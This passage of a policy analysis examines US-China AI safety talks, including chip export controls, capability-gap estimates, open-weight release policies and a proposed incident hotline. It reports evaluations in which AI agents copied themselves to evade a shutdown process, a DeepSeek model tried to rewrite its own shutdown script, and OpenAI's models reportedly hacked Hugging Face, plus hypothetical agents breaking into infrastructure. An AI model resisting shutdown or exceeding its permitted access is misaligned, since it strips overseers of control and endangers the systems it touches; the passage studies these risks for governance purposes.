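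A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and industry groups and some foreign governments oppose the new one, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Others think the bill does too little. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

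If these bills became law, a chips-for-safety deal would be even less likely, and China would have a grievance that its main American counterpart could not settle.

### How far ahead the United States is

Bessent says the United States can hold talks because it leads in AI. Every recent measurement shows a US lead, but estimates of its size vary widely.

Some estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI compare models' scores. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), used Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Bloomberg Intelligence tracked the performance gap month by month, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a smaller figure in October. The tester Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks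 into one index, and its latest ranking appears in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Others estimate how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the US government's estimate for one leading Chinese model. DeepSeek's own estimate is shorter, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with an index of general capability.

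Two studies cover only cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports American and British government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Shen (2026) gives the overall scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of that model's successor on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

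| Source | Date | What it compares | Chinese models' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | Users' preferences on Arena | 2.7% behind |
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | Spring 2026 | The developer's own assessment of V4 | 3 to 6 months behind |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Index of general capability | 7 months behind on average; range of 4 to 14 |
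| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Overall performance | 6% behind, from 9% in May |
| US and British testers, in Shen | July 2026 | Kimi K3's cyberattack ability | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance of top models | About 3% behind |
| UK AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges | An October model level with an American one from June |
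| Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu | December 2026 | Index weighted towards agents' tasks | 47 points, against 65 |

The percentages and the months are broadly consistent. Two models that score 94 and 97 on an easy test look almost equal, but the better one may solve many hard problems that the other can't. The harder tests in the table show larger gaps. China Daily's 3 percent and Artificial Analysis's 18 points are only two months apart, but the 18 points amount to a shortfall of 28 percent.

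The estimates in months also depend on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the nearest American model above or below it will make the gap too long or too short, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI separately finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by four months on average since January 2026, but that comparison is not between countries.

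It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Most figures from before the autumn suggest that it was shrinking. Huxiu reports that Artificial Analysis had the best Chinese model only 4 points behind the best American one in January. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index to give unpublished questions 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent (the two categories overlap), so the January figure is not comparable with current scores. Huxiu also reports that the gap widened from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. That is better evidence of a growing gap, though it covers a short period in which American companies released several models. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as chip controls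 and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

Most of the evidence fits a US lead of roughly four to eight months. That is enough to support Bessent's argument that China has something to learn from the United States, but short enough to limit how long the talks can be useful. UK AISI, a British government institute, observes that the gap gives advance notice of when a frontier ability will reach open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. If officials need a year to agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, an open-weight model may already have it.

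### Whether a trade forum invites linkage

The expiring trade truce topped the agenda at the New York session, which also covered AI and critical minerals, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quotes Bessent as saying officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

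In the US government, responsibility for AI safety and responsibility for chips have since moved closer together. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write. Bessent, who leads the safety talks and negotiates the trade truce, therefore also heads a department that drafts chip controls. In China, the Commerce Ministry both announced the September AI session and issued the November threat of countermeasures.

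There is some evidence that worries about US-China relations have already affected export controls. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". This is close to what the hawks fear, which is that officials will delay restrictions to protect good relations. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and he mentioned the wider relationship, not the AI dialogue.

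The trade setting can't be the only reason chip controls get linked to AI talks, because Chinese diplomats brought them up in Geneva, where no trade negotiation was going on. A trade forum may even help a little, since Chinese officials who can complain about chips in the trade session have less need to do so in the AI session. Bessent also knows both subjects well enough to keep them apart if he wants to.

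A negotiator who has to deliver a trade deal may not always want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks. He can treat a safety meeting as a favour to grant or postpone, and his counterpart can do the same. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero says that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new export controls and that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" with friendly parts of the administration before the G20 summit. That would mean negotiating about chips with some of the same people who are supposed to arrange the next AI session.

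An explicit chips-for-safety deal still looks unlikely. The administration has been tightening the controls, Congress wants to tighten them further, and China has been turning down chips it could have had. The trade forum makes a looser linkage more likely, in which a quarrel over chips or minerals delays the safety work or leaves no time for it. Several deadlines in early 2027 will test this. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and public comments on the remote-access rule close on 19 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must have licences by 17 February.

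## Whether the two countries fear the same dangers

Official talks need at least one danger that both governments take seriously. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the two governments barely had one, because the Chinese delegation reportedly treated American worries about losing control of AI as theoretical. By late 2026, Chinese standards officials and companies were also writing about that risk, and both countries worried openly about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They still fear different attackers, and they agree on little about threats to political order.

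### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

On 14 September, six days before the New York session, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, released the third version of its guidance on AI risks, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee prepared it under the direction of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee wrote that AI had made cyberattacks more automated and sophisticated and let attackers work on a larger scale, which could upset the balance between attack and defence. Bessent had given a similar warning about American banks in the spring.

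Chinese officials have more than criminals in mind. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the authorities regard Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to national security, and that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security. An American intelligence agency could use such a model to find the same software flaws that a criminal gang could. The two governments seem to agree on what these models can do, but Bessent's aim of keeping them from non-state actors doesn't cover American intelligence agencies, the users Beijing may fear most.

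Both countries also have rules or guidance that treat AI's help with weapons as a risk. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), TC260's 2025 guidance listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, and placed AI for designing pathogens in its "major" or "especially major" tiers. California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, treats help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk and requires developers to disclose their safety practices. At the federal level, Bessent has described the companies' cooperation as voluntary.

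The best evidence of what Chinese researchers do about these dangers comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model as usual, but a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. No model was in the red zone, where the developer should suspend development or release until the risk is lower.

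| Area | Where the lab placed the models in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Possibly yellow for most; the lab could not rule it out |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| AI research without human control | All green |
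| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The lab published a second round in February 2026, covering eight Chinese models and five American ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes harder cyber tests with 32 simulated targets. The easiest were single servers with one known flaw. In others, an AI agent had to find the vulnerable machines on a network, or break into one machine to reach the next. Each agent had up to five attempts at each target.

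Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into 59% of the single servers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke into 41%, as did GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI. On networks of several machines, the two American models succeeded 37% of the time and the best Chinese models 26%. No model could complete an attack in the most complex scenario.

A Chinese laboratory thus found that an American model was the most capable attacker, consistent with the American lead measured in other tests. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's findings on extreme risks were similar to his own company's. Officials have something specific to discuss if researchers in both countries get similar results.

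But the reassuring part of the February findings went out of date two months later, when Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for a general release. The February round also left out biological and chemical weapons, which could do the harm that is hardest to repair. The published evidence on them from the lab that ran that round dates from mid-2025 and is inconclusive.

Chinese experts often prioritize more familiar problems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese researchers led with a colleague from Cambridge, names crime and misuse, unreliable information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but not well enough understood. Its contributors did not speak for any government, but their ranking suggests that Chinese officials might find fraud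 or attacks on power grids more urgent to discuss than human extinction.

### Loss of human control

TC260 went further than Chinese diplomats had in Geneva. In its September preface, it wrote that AI had begun to improve itself, speeding up its own progress, and that people should watch whether AI advances faster than they can predict and control it. It made preventing loss of control one of its five principles and added an appendix on managing AI agents.

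China's courts have also addressed AI autonomy. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes the provider of an AI program liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

The TC260 guidance is not binding. In a state television interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reposted, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure a company's conduct against. TC260 also wrote that the first priority was to promote AI innovation and development. Chinese officials now describe loss of control as a real danger, but they haven't said they would slow development because of it.

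Shanghai AI Lab has tried to measure one form of the danger, self-replication. In its test, an agent ran as an online service while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of that service. Researchers told the agent to keep the service available, then watched whether it would set up a separate copy of itself that the process couldn't reach.

The test covered 21 model variants, most of them from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the separate copy in 70% of runs with its extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50%. Fourteen variants never succeeded, some because they kept adding copies where the process was deleting them.

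This is weaker evidence of runaway AI than it might appear. The agent had to copy itself to complete its task, so a high score shows that a model can replicate when a task requires it. It doesn't show that the model wanted to survive or would copy itself without such a task. The ability still matters, because a model that can copy itself is harder to shut down.

A second Chinese institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is working on similar questions. Its *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for frontier risks.

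In the United States, companies have expressed more concern about loss of control than President Trump has. He called AI "almost completely good" in November. Later that month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and his company has postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. OpenAI also wrote in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

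The language of American policy has moved in the other direction. A China Focus essay points out that the government's AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, as did the international network of such institutes. The essay argues that "safety" suggests a shared weakness, while "security" suggests an advantage over others. That may read too much into names, since Bessent wanted to discuss runaway agents with the Chinese in September. Even so, TC260's preface is closer to Anthropic's warnings than to anything Trump has said on the subject.

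### Military escalation

In military matters, each country is the other's main source of danger, but both fear that a malfunction or a misunderstanding could start a conflict that neither wants. In Lima in 2024, both governments affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese representatives at the United Nations have urged caution with military AI to prevent miscalculation and an arms race. Bessent and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua have both raised the risk of misunderstandings.

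Yet public research barely addresses this danger. The World Internet Conference report excludes military uses, and none of Shanghai AI Lab's seven areas covers the use of AI by armed forces. American and Chinese researchers can test two models to compare how well they attack a server, but armed forces keep secret the information needed to compare how two armies would react to a false alarm. The finance and trade officials leading the present talks don't control that information either.

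### Threats to political order

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to placing equal emphasis on development and security. The regulation also bars content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials can use the same word for the danger from a model that helps build a weapon and the danger from a model that criticises the Communist Party. US law protects such criticism of the government.

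American officials have a different political worry, Chinese misuse of AI, which they complained about in Geneva. They probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Each government could therefore see the other's policy as part of the danger.

Manipulation is a possible common subject for specialists, who could compare measurements of persuasion. It is a poor candidate for official talks because the two governments would disagree over which opinions AI must not change. Shanghai AI Lab found most of the models it tested in 2025 persuasive enough to place in the yellow zone. In February, Liu and colleagues reported a training method that made models less easily persuaded, reducing shifts in their opinions by up to 62% without weakening their general abilities.

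### Testing a model and holding it back

Shanghai AI Lab's work shows that Chinese researchers take several of the dangers seriously and look for them in Chinese models as well as American ones. It can't show whether a Chinese company would hold back a release because of a bad result. The lab tested models that were already available, so its findings came too late to delay their release. The lab advises suspending models rated red, but none of the 18 models in the first round received that rating, so nobody had to decide whether to suspend one.

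The lab acknowledges that its testers may not have found everything the models could do, and that in some areas it had no studies of how much a model helps a person. A determined attacker might get better results than the testers did.

A company's decision is stronger evidence of what it fears when the decision costs it money. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited access to Mythos. The closest Chinese example so far is M4, a model MiniMax released in early December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and combined flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the general release and said it would offer them only to a limited number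 of Chinese research institutions.

The report appeared in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that was praising Chinese companies as responsible, and it relies on MiniMax's own account. If that account is accurate, a Chinese company has tested a model for a danger that worries American officials and changed the release because of the results.

On 3 December DeepSeek named four risks in a general policy: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model (Zhao, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). For each risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. They then compare the model with others and place it in one of three tiers.

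| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Success in the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | Level with the strongest open-weight model or better, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond it | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

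The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, legal, safety, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, a doubt that applies to American companies too. In early December the policy was only days old, and DeepSeek had not yet announced holding back any model under it.

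Another weakness of the tiers is that a rival's release can lower the requirements, because DeepSeek compares its models with what is already available. A model that needed committee approval one month could fall into L1 the next if another company had released something more dangerous. DeepSeek could fairly reply that its own model would then add little new danger. But if several companies adopted the same rule, one careless release would lower the requirements for all of them.

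### Open weights and the aim of May

Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors. A company can pursue this aim with a closed model by guarding it against theft and refusing suspicious customers, but the aim is impossible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, including criminals and terrorists.

A developer also can't withdraw an open model once it has published it, though it can open a closed one at any time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Even if the developer deletes the file from its website, copies remain on other people's computers. The developer can't see how those people use the model or block anyone who abuses it. It can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

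Once one person has removed the model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary training for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident. Three of Tse's co-authors work at Z.AI, one of China's main publishers of open-weight models, so the warning does not come only from American competitors.

Anyone who downloads a published model also gets it without the filters that the company runs on its own service. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tested one DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

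Running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements rule out many amateurs, but a profitable ransomware gang could probably rent the computers it needed.

Chinese companies have reasons to accept these risks. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour. Low prices and freedom to adapt the models have also won Chinese companies customers abroad who would otherwise depend on American services. Export controls may be another reason, since a company short of chips can reach more users if they run the model on their own computers. Open models also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese developers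 promoting open models because security teams can inspect and modify them, and Hugging Face used one to defend itself that summer.

The practice has political support, though with reservations. In a July speech, Xi called for countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but also to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals. A month before Webster's article, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought stricter regulation might be close because Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

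Then, in October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was still allowing the flow of open models but making clear that it could stop it.

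The proposal covers the transfer of a Chinese model itself but exempts foreigners who use one through a website or app. Officials may have drawn the line there to protect valuable technology, and registration doesn't prove that anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. But the line also makes sense for safety, because a company can't recall a downloaded model the way it can cut off an online user. The new rules could give Beijing a way to stop a dangerous open release.

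The American companies Google and Meta have also released open-weight models, and Shanghai AI Lab tested several of them. An agreement that restricted Chinese open-weight models but not American ones would confirm Chinese suspicions that Washington uses safety to hold back competitors.

### What the governments could still agree on

A general ban on open weights is therefore unlikely, but the two governments could agree that companies should test a model thoroughly before they publish it. They could begin with two practices that some Chinese developers already accept. DeepSeek says that before it publishes a model, it will test it without the filters used in its online service. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers have fewer ways to correct a mistake in an open model.

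Testers should also try to remove a model's safeguards, because attackers will. A good test score means little if a week of retraining makes the model dangerous.

Companies could also offer a model online first and release its weights some months later. DeepSeek already requires separate approvals for the two, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The delay would give banks and software makers time to use the online version to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could run the model privately. It would do much less against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them cannot be patched like software.

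For those weapons, the governments could set a firmer rule that no company should publish the weights of a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making one. Companies would lose few customers, and most open models would be unaffected. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed a related measure at the UN Security Council in September, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He offered it as an example of a small agreement that every country could accept. A rule about publication would do more, because terrorists already break the law and a ban on use would not stop them.

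Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on how much help counts as substantial and who runs the tests. American specialists could test a Chinese company's model after it was published, but by then it could not be withdrawn if the results were bad.

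## Whether an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into the control system of a Chinese power station. The engineers on duty see an intruder working through American servers but can't tell whether an intelligence agency sent it, a criminal gang stole the model, or the agent went beyond its instructions during a test. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is meant for such cases. Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the intruder was a malfunctioning or stolen model before Chinese officials mistook the break-in for an American attack and retaliated in kind.

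If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government could have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A group of American and Chinese security experts, whose meetings help inform the official talks, described both cases shortly before the New York session.

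Christian Ruhl imagined slower and stranger cases in Lawfare in June 2024. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In another, a very capable AI system trained by a company in a third country starts amassing money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China notices first and, since neither government is to blame, calls Washington to ask for help.

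Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. It would not restrain either country's AI development or change which of them is ahead, and it has no enforcement or verification. In September, Bessent similarly described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparent". Such a channel succeeds if it changes what a government believes during a crisis, and that depends heavily on details neither government has published.

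### What the governments have not published

Each government announced the channel in a single sentence. Bessent added a little on 10 November, when he spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He did not say how rapid or how serious. At least four things are still unknown:

- Who staffs the line. A finance official, a diplomat and a specialist in testing models would each understand a different part of the message, and somebody has to be awake at three in the morning.
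- What counts as an incident. The American proposal in New York concerned incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also reported. The September texts do not include that limit or any other.
- How fast notice is due, and whether the clock starts when the incident begins, when a company discovers it or when the government hears about it.
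- What the receiver must do. It might have to acknowledge the message, answer questions, keep the contents secret or hold off any response while the two sides establish the facts.

The receiver's duties matter as much as the sender's. A useful warning might describe a flaw in software that both countries use, and nothing announced so far would stop the receiver from exploiting that flaw before engineers fix it. A government that fears this will send vaguer warnings or send them later.

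### The Moscow hotline and the Beijing lines

The usual model for an incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it in October when she proposed a secure AI line to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio, partly to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link the following June. It was a teletype line, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the chance that an interpreter's mistake would make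 things worse. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages of literature.

The hotline's best-known use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet forces in the area could see the planes heading towards a war but could not tell why, so President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate.

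An AI channel would have to do something similar. Johnson's message had two advantages that a message about AI might lack. He knew the facts when he sent it, and the Soviets could soon check his claim by seeing whether the planes attacked or turned back.

The hotline was for emergencies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange routine notices. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Routine notices keep the staff in practice and make an unannounced launch stand out. *Finding Firmer Ground*, a study of how Cold War measures might suit relations between the United States and China, focuses on the centres, direct links and regular dialogues because all three worked well at the time.

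The American lines to Beijing have a worse record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, lists the failures. Beijing did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left it dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing never formally suspended the link, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several related military talks, which made the link unusable in practice.

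Elmgren and Koh blame politics rather than the equipment, since Beijing has used silence to show displeasure. Another reason may be that an official who answers before the leadership has settled on a position risks saying the wrong thing. Hostility alone can't explain the silence, because the Soviet Union was at least as hostile. But Soviet and American leaders had both just lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and each had reason to believe the other was frightened too. No AI incident has yet given American and Chinese leaders a comparable shared scare.

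The 1999 case also shows that answering is not enough. American officials said the bombing was an accident and that planners using faulty maps had picked the wrong building, but the Chinese government did not accept this. If an American president says that an AI agent entered a Chinese network by mistake, some people in Beijing will remember the 1999 explanation and may doubt the new one.

Incidents at sea would be the hardest to separate from older disputes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) describes a rise in Chinese military exercises around Taiwan and growing concern about a clash between American, Chinese and Philippine forces over Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. If Ruhl's drone went astray in either place, Beijing would probably object to its presence, whatever had gone wrong with its software. A malfunctioning agent in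 a company's data centre would not raise a territorial dispute, so Beijing might answer an AI line limited to civilian incidents even when it did not answer the military lines.

### Two designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh, of the Washington think tank IAPS, published their proposal before the New York session. They propose a light but formal channel through which each side can notify the other of an urgent AI incident. Their examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft and spread of frontier model weights, and a hijacked AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. They think the existing lines of communication are too slow and lack people who could interpret a technical message.

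They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and puts people or property in enough danger to need a fast response on a large scale. Their definition leaves out problems that build up gradually, such as a decline in a model's performance, and clearly hostile acts by a state, which they would send to other channels.

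The proposed line would be voluntary and would carry only facts about the incident, not accusations, exchanges of intelligence or arguments about how the world should govern AI. The two sides would use it regularly between emergencies, for the same reason that the hotline's operators sent each other literature. Messages would follow a shared template, which could borrow from existing databases and reporting frameworks for AI incidents.

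Elmgren and Koh suggest staffing the channel with both diplomats and technical specialists. The State Department would lead for the United States because it already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre. CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, would supply the expertise, since it is the government's main contact with AI developers and has agreements with the leading ones to test models before release. China would be represented by the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which oversees security assessments of new models. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to suffer when relations worsen.

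They expect Americans to worry mainly that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They answer that neither side can extract concessions for something both want. As evidence of Chinese interest, they cite the 2025 national emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi's repeated calls for risk warning and emergency response systems. This is decent evidence that Beijing takes AI emergencies seriously at home, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials would tell Americans about one.

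*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, places the alert line inside a larger standing body. That body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee specialist subgroups, which would include people from industry and the armed forces. The military members are a clear difference from the design by Elmgren and Koh, though Elmgren worked on both.

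The review after an incident is the most valuable addition. A notice sent in the first hours will contain mistakes, and a government that knows it can correct them later has less reason to wait until it is certain. A review would also let each side learn whether the other's first account was honest, which would help it decide how much to trust the next one.

Godek and Elmgren take their structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them practically useful. But the maritime meetings were among those that China cancelled after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only later. That makes the precedent less encouraging, because a channel that closes for a year or more whenever relations are bad will be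 unavailable when misunderstanding is most likely.

Neither design matches what the governments have built so far, because Elmgren and Koh do not suggest the US Treasury or China's trade officials as hosts. Bessent and He Lifeng could get a message to their presidents quickly, but they would need specialists to explain it to them.

Public health offers a different model from the hotline. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), published just after Xi's visit, draws this comparison, and Elmgren and Koh also draw on health for their principles. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, use four questions to set the threshold for reporting an outbreak: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government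 must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of making that assessment.

A test like this would be useful for AI incidents because officials can apply it before they understand the cause. An unfamiliar AI agent moving through servers in several countries would meet it on the first day. But the regulations were in force when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, and local officials still held back information in the first weeks. A clear rule does not help much if the people with the information expect to be punished for reporting it.

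### If OpenAI's models had hacked a Chinese company

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies operate in the United States, so they could deal with each other directly, and neither had to wonder whether a foreign government was involved. If the target had been a similar company in Hangzhou, the two companies might have had neither advantage, and the United States and China still lack much of what they would need to handle such an incident.

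| Who | Earliest evidence | Where the news could go next |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company | Unfamiliar logins, and the addresses of the servers behind them | To Chinese officials, and perhaps to whoever owned the servers |
| Chinese officials | The company's report | To Washington, if they chose to ask |
| OpenAI | Records of what its models had done, once somebody read them | To US officials, largely at the company's discretion |
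| US officials | OpenAI's report, or a question from Beijing | To Beijing, if they chose to tell |

The Chinese company might well have been the first to know that something was wrong, but only OpenAI could have explained it. For the explanation to reach Hangzhou, OpenAI would have had to find the records, understand them and tell Washington, and Washington would have had to tell Beijing. None of the terms announced since would have required Washington to do so. The September texts commit the two governments to setting up a channel but not to sending anything through it. Bessent's talk of rapid warnings in November comes closest, but he was describing future work, and a break-in at one private company might not have counted as serious.

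Companies have no firm duty to report incidents either. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the report goes to a state emergency office, and the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The hacking of a technology company would probably not qualify. Without a domestic reporting rule, American officials may have no information to send to Beijing. Cantwell's October plan would help, because it combines the line to Beijing with required safety standards and the reporting of serious failures to American authorities.

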